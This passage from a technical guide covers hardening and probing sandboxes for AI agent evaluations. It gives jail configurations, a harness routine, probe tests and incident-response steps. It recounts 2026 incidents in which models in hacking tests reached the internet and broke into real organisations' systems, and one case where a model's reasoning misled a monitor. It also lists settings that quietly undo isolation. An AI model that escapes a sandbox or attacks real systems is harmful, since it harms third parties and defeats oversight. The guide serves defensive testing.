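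A task could behave differently in the two versions for two reasons. Docker applies its standard seccomp filter, whereas the script above passes none to `bwrap`. Docker also prevents programs from starting directly from `/tmp` and `/home/agent` unless the builder adds `exec` to the mount options. The `size` option works in the short `tmpfs` form, but Docker's Compose reference lists only `mode`, `uid` and `gid` for that form, so the builder should check the sizes with `df`.

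With Inspect, the tester should also set `max_sandboxes` to 6. The default for Docker is twice the number of processors, which would allow 16 jails on the example host. If tasks need different amounts of memory, Inspect can fill in each task's limit, as in `mem_limit: ${SAMPLE_METADATA_MEMORY_LIMIT-1gb}`. `memswap_limit` then needs the same expression.

### The harness routine

This pseudocode uses the `run` function from the section on limits. The function limits the output and, if it stops the command, returns the reason.

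```
run_test(project, test_file):
    check test_file against the template's pattern
    id = an unused run number
    create /srv/runs/id, open only to the harness's user
    try:
        copy project into /srv/runs/id/workspace
        start = current time
        code, output, total, stopped = run(
            ["/srv/jail/run-test", id, test_file],
            env = only XDG_RUNTIME_DIR,
            seconds = 195)
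        elapsed = current time - start
        status = exit code in status.json, if there is one
        kills = oom_kill in the slice's memory.events

        if stopped:            reason = stopped
        else if kills > 0:     reason = "memory"
        else if elapsed > 180: reason = "time"
        else if no status:     reason = "jail failed"
        else:                  reason = "finished"

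        results = collect the permitted files
        save reason, code, status, elapsed, total
        return reason, output, results
    finally:
        stop jails-id.slice
        delete /srv/runs/id
```

The routine reads the memory counter from the slice because the scope's own cgroup disappears when its last process exits. The slice remains until the harness stops it, and its counter includes the cgroups below it. If the agent runs several commands under one run number, the harness has to subtract the earlier count.

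"Jail failed" should end the test item with an error.

For Docker, the harness replaces the directory and the script with the four commands above. It can read the counter with `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.events` in the container, but only before `down`.

### Three adjustments and their costs

**One writable cache.** A task that compiles C code may run much faster with `ccache`, which reuses earlier compiler results. `ccache` also writes to its cache, so a read-only mount isn't enough. This bubblewrap line, placed after the one for `/home/agent`, lets the command read a prepared cache and keeps its changes in memory:

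```
--overlay-src /srv/jail/ccache --tmp-overlay /home/agent/.cache/ccache
```

The new entries count towards the 1 GiB and disappear after each command. In Compose, a second volume at the same path keeps them for the whole test item. Test items shouldn't share that volume.

**Access to one package mirror.** In the bubblewrap version, `--unshare-net` stays, and `socat` in the jail relays a loopback port to the mirror's socket in a mounted directory:

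```
--ro-bind /srv/mirror/socket /run/mirror
--setenv PIP_INDEX_URL http://127.0.0.1:3141/simple/
```

In Compose, an internal network has to replace `network_mode: none`, because Compose rejects a service that has both `network_mode` and `networks`:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    networks: [packages]
    environment:
      PIP_INDEX_URL: http://mirror:3141/simple/
      PIP_TRUSTED_HOST: mirror
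  mirror:
    image: package-mirror:1.0.0
    networks: [packages]
networks:
  packages:
    internal: true
```

The agent has to install packages in the workspace because the root is read-only and bubblewrap's home directory lasts for only one command. A bigger drawback is that the agent can attack the package mirror, so the mirror needs the restrictions described in the network section.

**A graphics processor.** For one NVIDIA card, these lines go between `--dev /dev` and `--remount-ro /dev`:

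```
--dev-bind /dev/nvidiactl /dev/nvidiactl
--dev-bind /dev/nvidia-uvm /dev/nvidia-uvm
--dev-bind /dev/nvidia0 /dev/nvidia0
```

An ordinary `--bind` would show the device files but wouldn't let the command use them. The jail also needs NVIDIA libraries that match the host's driver version, so a driver update can break an unchanged image. In Compose, the `gpus` setting requests a GPU, and NVIDIA's container toolkit supplies the libraries.

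The command can now send requests to a large driver in the host's kernel, and a flaw in that driver could give it control of the host. The cgroup's memory limit doesn't cover the card's own memory, so two jails that share a card can make each other fail. Giving each jail its own card avoids this conflict but costs more.

### Comparing an existing configuration

Anyone reviewing an existing jail can compare it with these files and ask why any lines are missing. For example, the script in *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* runs Claude Code on a developer's machine. It keeps network access because Claude Code has to reach its model. It also mounts a new `/proc` without `--unshare-pid`, so the agent can see the host's processes, and it sets no limits and doesn't clear the environment. Its author wants to protect other files on the machine and accepts that data from the current project could leak.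 That is reasonable for personal work, but the script is too open for a test.

AkitaOnRails' *ai-jail* (2026) describes a tool that generates the bubblewrap command. Its `--dry-run --verbose` options print the full command for review. In normal mode, the tool mounts the Docker socket if it finds one. Lockdown mode disables Docker and the network and clears the environment, but it also makes the project read-only, so an agent can't fix a bug in it. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, the tool continues without it and gives no warning.

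Compose files need the same scrutiny, especially those that come with a downloaded benchmark. Docker advises treating a Compose project as code to run, because its settings can read any file that the user can access. Several short settings can undo the jail:

- `use_api_socket` gives the container access to the container engine and the user's registry credentials.
- `post_start` can run a command as root with full privileges, even if the service itself runs as user 1000.
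- `extends` imports settings from another file. Compose combines lists such as `cap_add` instead of replacing them, so a privilege from the other file remains.

`docker compose config` prints the merged configuration. Its output may include secrets from files the project refers to, so the tester should run it under an account that has no secrets.

### Checklist

| Check | Bubblewrap | Compose |
|---|---|---|
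| The jail has no network | `--unshare-net` | `network_mode: none` |
| The root directory is read-only | `--remount-ro /` after all mounts | `read_only: true` |
| Only the workspace keeps changes | One `--bind` | One volume, no host directories |
| The jail contains no control sockets | No mount of the host's `/run` or `/tmp` | No socket mounts, no `use_api_socket` |
| The environment contains no secrets | `--clearenv`, and a harness that passes one variable | No `env_file`, no variables without values |
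| The command isn't root | `--uid 1000` | `user: "1000:1000"` |
| The command can't gain privileges | `--cap-drop ALL`, `--disable-userns` | `cap_drop: [ALL]`, `no-new-privileges` |
| Host processes are invisible | `--unshare-pid` with `--proc /proc` | No `pid: host` |
| A seccomp filter is active | `--seccomp`, if the builder has a filter | Docker's standard filter |
| Memory has a limit and swap is off | `MemoryMax`, `MemorySwapMax=0` | Equal `mem_limit` and `memswap_limit` |
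| Processes and processor time have limits | `TasksMax`, `CPUQuota` | `pids_limit`, `cpus` |
| Temporary directories have limits | `--size` before each `--tmpfs` | `size=` for each entry, `shm_size` |
| The workspace can't fill the host's disk | Separate partition, size check by the harness | The same |
| Each command has a time limit | Inner and outer `timeout`, harness timer | Inner `timeout`, harness timer, `docker kill` |
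| The command has no terminal or input | `--new-session`, `/dev/null` | No `tty`, `exec -T`, `/dev/null` |
| Output has a limit | Harness | Harness |
| The programs stay the same | Unpacked image | Fixed image, `pull_policy: never` |
| A broken jail stops the test | No exit code in `status.json` | Error from `up` or `exec` |
| Nothing remains after the run | Stop the slice, delete the run's directory | `down --volumes` |

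## Testing the jail before an agent uses it

A jail may not enforce everything in its configuration file. systemd can ignore a processor limit without reporting an error, a second settings file can override the first, and the harness may start a different container from the one the tester reviewed. The builder therefore needs to test the jail with *probes*, which are harmless commands that try to do what the jail should prevent.

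### Sending the probes along the agent's path

A probe has to go through the same harness function as the agent's commands, with the same user, image and settings. If testers instead open a shell with `docker exec -it jail bash -l`, they are testing a login shell with a terminal, which the agent never gets.

In Claude Code, a line that the user types at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test lines. If Claude offers to repeat a failed line outside the sandbox, the user should decline. Reading the command's output is also safer than relying on Claude's summary of it.

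The harness in the previous section runs one test file with `pytest`, so the probes can be a test file too. They need no model and take exactly the path that the agent's tests will take. Before starting the harness, the tester plants a fake key, a fake secret and a recognisable process on the host:

```
echo jail-probe-7f3a91 > ~/.ssh/probe_key
export PROBE_SECRET=jail-probe-7f3a91
sleep 86400 &
```

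The harness then runs this file as `tests/test_jail.py` in an otherwise empty workspace:

```python
import errno
import os
import socket
import subprocess

ALLOWED = set("""PATH HOME USER TMPDIR LANG TZ TERM COLUMNS
    PYTHONHASHSEED PWD PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST PYTEST_VERSION""".split())

def error(function, *args):
    try:
        function(*args)
    except OSError as problem:
        return problem.errno

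def connect(address, port):
    socket.create_connection((address, port), timeout=5).close()

def test_network():
    with socket.create_server(("127.0.0.1", 0)) as server:
        connect(*server.getsockname())                # control
    assert error(connect, "203.0.113.10", 443) == errno.ENETUNREACH
    assert error(connect, "169.254.169.254", 80) == errno.ENETUNREACH
    assert error(socket.getaddrinfo, "probe.example.org",
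                 443) == socket.EAI_AGAIN

def test_files():
    open("/workspace/probe", "w").close()             # control
    for folder in "/", "/usr/", "/etc/":
        assert error(open, folder + "probe", "w") == errno.EROFS
    open(__file__).close()                            # control
    assert error(open, "/home/tester/.ssh/probe_key") == errno.ENOENT

def test_environment():
    assert os.environ["HOME"] == "/home/agent"        # control
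    assert set(os.environ) <= ALLOWED

def test_processes():
    child = subprocess.Popen(["sleep", "5"])
    seen = [open(f"/proc/{number}/cmdline").read().split("\0")
            for number in os.listdir("/proc") if number.isdigit()]
    child.kill()
    child.wait()
    assert ["sleep", "5", ""] in seen                 # control
    assert ["sleep", "86400", ""] not in seen

def test_user():
    with open("/proc/self/status") as file:
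        status = dict(line.split(":", 1) for line in file)
    assert status["Uid"].split() == ["1000"] * 4
    assert int(status["CapEff"], 16) == 0
    assert int(status["CapPrm"], 16) == 0
    assert int(status["NoNewPrivs"]) == 1

def test_process_limit():
    children, problem = [], None
    def start():
        children.append(subprocess.Popen(["sleep", "30"]))
    while len(children) < 200 and problem is None:
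        problem = error(start)
    for child in children:
        child.kill()
        child.wait()
    assert len(children) > 100                        # control
    assert problem == errno.EAGAIN
```

The address `203.0.113.10` and the name `probe.example.org` stand for a web server that the tester controls, and `/home/tester` stands for the home directory of the harness's account. In the Compose version, `ALLOWED` must also include the image's own variables and `HOSTNAME`.

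### Probes and their controls

A failed probe proves little about the jail if it would have failed without the jail too. A connection to an outside server also fails if the server is down, and a key also appears to be missing if the tester misspelled its path. Each probe therefore needs a *control*, a similar action that must succeed.

| Probe | Expected result in the jail | Control that must succeed |
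|---|---|---|
| Connect to an outside address by number | "Network is unreachable" | The host can connect to the same address, and the probe can connect to a server inside the jail |
| Look up an outside name | "Temporary failure in name resolution" | The host can look up the same name |
| Connect to `169.254.169.254` | "Network is unreachable" | On a cloud machine, the host can connect |
| Read the planted key | "No such file or directory" | The host can read the key, and the probe can read a file in the workspace |
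| Write outside the workspace | "Read-only file system" | The probe can write in the workspace |
| Print the environment | Only the permitted variables | `HOME` has the jail's value, and `PROBE_SECRET` is set in the shell that starts the harness |
| List processes | No `sleep 86400` | A process that the probe starts appears in the list |
| Show the user ID and capabilities | ID 1000, no capabilities, no_new_privs set | The same check in a root shell on the host shows ID 0 and a list of capabilities |
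| Start 200 processes | "Resource temporarily unavailable" | More than 100 processes start first |
| Allocate 1,200 MiB of memory | The harness records "memory" | A run that allocates 400 MiB finishes |
| Sleep for 200 seconds | The harness records "time" after about 180 seconds | A run that sleeps for one second finishes |
| Keep two processes busy for 10 seconds | About 10 seconds of processor time in total | One busy process alone also gets about 10 seconds |
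| Write 300 MiB to `/tmp` | "No space left on device" | The probe can write 100 MiB |

The memory and time probes need their own test files because they normally end the run. In Python, `b"x" * (1200 * 2**20)` fills 1,200 MiB. Each probe exceeds its limit only slightly, so a missing limit won't harm the host.

The exact error matters because a command can fail even if the jail is open. For example, on a machine without a metadata service, a connection to `169.254.169.254` may time out, so the test accepts only "Network is unreachable". "Name or service not known" usually means that a name server answered the lookup. If a write to `/usr` fails with "Permission denied", the file system is probably writable and only the file's owner and permissions stopped the command, so an agent that became root could change the programs there.

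If the jail has a controlled exit, direct connections should still fail as in the table. The tester also sends two requests through the proxy, one to a permitted host and one to a forbidden host. Claude Code's proxy answers a forbidden request with status 403, but other proxies may use a different code.

The probes need testing too. The tester can remove one protection at a time from a copy of the configuration and check that the matching probe fails. For example, `test_network` must fail when `--unshare-net` is removed. If it still passes, it doesn't detect missing network isolation. Under gVisor, some probes need different expected values.

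### When protection disappears without an error

People notice a jail that refuses too much when the first task fails, but a missing jail is harder to notice because every command works. Three widely used systems can lose their protection without causing a command to fail.

**Claude Code.** By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required package such as bubblewrap is missing. These settings make it exit at startup instead, and stop it from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox:

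```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

These settings are best kept in a file passed with `--settings`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code 2.1.285 and later then also ignores settings in a repository that would loosen the sandbox, such as a list of commands to run outside it. Such a list in the user's own settings still applies, so the tester should check that it is empty.

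GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how GitLab sandboxes flows, the jobs its AI agents run on a build machine called a runner. The sandbox uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime, `srt`. If `srt` is missing from the container image or can't create the necessary namespaces, the flow runs anyway, with a warning in the job log. GitLab's network rules then have no effect, and the flow can reach anything the runner can reach.

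An administrator can select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. A project can't turn this setting off in its configuration file. But the setting only checks that the job has an `srt` command, and a project with its own image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner to limit what unsandboxed jobs can reach, which also protects against a fake `srt`.

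**Inspect.** A custom Compose file may lack the `network_mode: none` line that Inspect would have generated. A first step in each test item can check for this:

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import solver
from inspect_ai.util import sandbox

PROBE = """
import socket
s = socket.socket()
s.settimeout(5)
print(s.connect_ex(("203.0.113.10", 443)))
"""

@solver
def require_offline():
    async def solve(state, generate):
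        result = await sandbox().exec(["python3", "-c", PROBE])
        if result.stdout.strip() != "101":
            raise RuntimeError("The jail may have a network.")
        return state
    return solve
```

On Linux, 101 is the error number for "Network is unreachable". Any other output, or none, raises an error, so the check also fails closed if Python is missing. The tester puts `require_offline()` before the agent in the task's list of solvers, the steps Inspect runs for each item. If the Compose file has several services, the check must run in each one.

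The same check detects a run that somebody has switched to Inspect's `local` sandbox type, perhaps for debugging. According to UK AISI, a sandbox type set for the whole evaluation generally overrides the one set in the task, so a leftover command-line option could make a task run without the jail it specifies.

### Evaluations that had internet access by mistake

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that tests they believed were offline were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. In each exercise, the model had to break into the systems of an invented company and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between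 Anthropic and Irregular, the machines did have access, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

The connection was open, so the models didn't need to break out of anything. Neither company had noticed the open connection. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

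That review missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

Meta's case came to light in August. The sandbox was supposed to isolate the model from the web, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*. A Meta spokesperson told CNN that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

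Google confirmed a similar case in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Irregular had tested Gemini in May, and Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that the model was not supposed to have internet access. Gemini got into three companies' systems with passwords it had guessed or found. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* says one of the companies had the same name as the invented target, while Financial Express says all three did. OpenAI disclosed an incident at Irregular with the same cause.

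Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was on by mistake. It traces the problem to a single scenario, whose invented company name matched a real domain that a background check had missed. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were in total.

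One attempt to connect to an outside address before the first run should have revealed the mistake in each case. This test has to run on every machine in the exercise. Anthropic says the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed during the evaluation, so a test run only in the agent's own container might have missed it in some environments.

A second check is whether the names of invented companies match real domains. Irregular now wants to repeat this check before each run, because somebody can register a matching domain at any time. Giving the companies domain names that end in `.test` is simpler, because that ending is reserved for testing and nobody can register it.

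When two organisations share the work, each may assume that the other has cut off the network. The organisation that supplies the model should therefore run the probes itself or ask for their results. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

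Anthropic also asks partners to phrase limits in the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still makes sense, but a claim that it was closed would be false and can give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

### When to repeat the probes

The complete set takes a few minutes, mostly because of the time limit. A shorter set takes a few seconds, so the harness can run it before every test item.

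| Occasion | What to run |
|---|---|
| A new jail or a new machine | The complete set, including the runs with one protection removed |
| A change to the configuration, image, harness, kernel or isolation software | The complete set |
| The start of an evaluation | The complete set, and a check of all invented names |
| The start of each test item | The network, planted key and user ID probes |
| The end of each test item | A search on the host for leftover processes and containers |

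An update counts as a change even if nobody edited the configuration, because a new version of Docker or systemd may treat an old setting differently. The short set of tests should run in the same container the agent will use, and the harness should delete the probe files before the agent starts.

Probes find missing protections, but they can't find an unknown flaw in the kernel or in a service that the jail is allowed to use. When the model being tested has strong hacking skills, Anthropic recommends asking it to look for weaknesses in the jail, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. The prompt should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. A person should supervise the attempt closely, and it should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

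Anthropic also asks partners to confirm before the run that each task can be solved.

### What to record outside the jail

The harness should write its log to a place that no jail can reach, and preferably send a copy to another machine. Someone who later has to find out what happened will need these records:

- the complete text of every command, with its time, run number, exit status and the reason it ended
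- the model's messages and, where the provider supplies it, its reasoning
- the results of all probes and controls
- a checksum of the configuration, the image's digest, and the versions of the kernel and the isolation software
- every connection that the proxy or the host's firewall allowed or refused

The versions and checksums show which runs used a faulty configuration. Without them, the tester may have to treat every run as suspect.

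The firewall log should show no traffic from an offline jail, so even one such entry deserves attention. The tester can also search the commands and their output for public network addresses and web addresses. Anthropic used a simple search like this to narrow its 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

Inspect can record when each command in a sandbox starts and ends. UK AISI recommends running `inspect trace anomalies` to find commands that timed out, failed or never finished. This helps identify a command that kept running after the harness stopped waiting for it.

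### Which alarms to set

Some events should never happen in a correct jail, and the harness can stop the run immediately when one does. Other events may be harmless, so a person has to look at them.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An outside connection succeeds from an offline jail | Stop every run with the same configuration |
| The planted key's text appears in a command's output | Stop every run with the same configuration |
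| A process from the jail is still running after cleanup | Start no new runs on this machine until somebody has found the cause |
| A control fails | Hold the run and repair the probe |
| The agent tries to connect out, searches for credentials or looks for control sockets | Ask a person to read the transcript |

InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* (2026) suggests watching the agent's behaviour as well as the infrastructure. The signals it lists include unexpected commands, attempts to reach credentials, and repeated failures followed by alternative approaches. These are rare enough in an ordinary coding task for a person to check.

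In a test of hacking skill, attacks are part of the task. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools flag most of the models' legitimate attacks. Real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. An alarm triggered by any connection to an address outside the exercise avoids much of this difficulty, because it doesn't need to judge whether an action looks hostile. Any such connection is a reason to stop the test.

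The model's explanation of its own actions is weaker evidence. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the run. These monitors caught the other main incidents but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new real-time monitors caught these behaviours reliably in the same tests. If one detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

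The person who receives the alarm must be able to end the evaluation without asking permission. If nobody is available at night, the harness should stop the run and leave it stopped until morning.

### When a probe fails during a run

The tester should first look at the control. If it failed as well, the probe is probably broken, and the run can wait until somebody has repaired it. If the control succeeded, the jail is open, and the response should proceed in this order:

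1. **Stop the agent.** The harness sends no more commands and starts no new test items. With Docker, `docker pause` freezes the container's processes without deleting anything. With bubblewrap, the harness stops the run's slice but skips the step that deletes the run's directory.
2. **Cut the connection from the host.** The tester disconnects the container from its network or blocks its traffic in the host's firewall, and does the same for every other jail with this configuration.
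3. **Save the evidence.** This includes the logs, the workspace, the image and the exact configuration. The harness's automatic cleanup has to be off.
4. **Replace exposed credentials.** Any real key that the command could have reached needs replacing, even if the log shows no sign that the agent read it.
5. **Find the beginning.** The last successful probe gives the earliest time at which the jail could have opened. Every run since then needs a review. With a probe before each item, this may be one run instead of several months of them.
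6. **Look for effects outside.** Ending the run doesn't remove accounts, uploads or programs that the agent has left elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious Python package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
7. **Tell the people affected.** Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations three days after it had identified the incidents. The two that it could reach had not noticed the activity.
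8. **Repair and repeat.** The tester adds a probe that fails under the old configuration and passes under the new one, then runs the complete set before any agent starts again.

The affected runs shouldn't count towards a score, even if the agent did nothing harmful. If the network was open, the agent may have looked up the answer.
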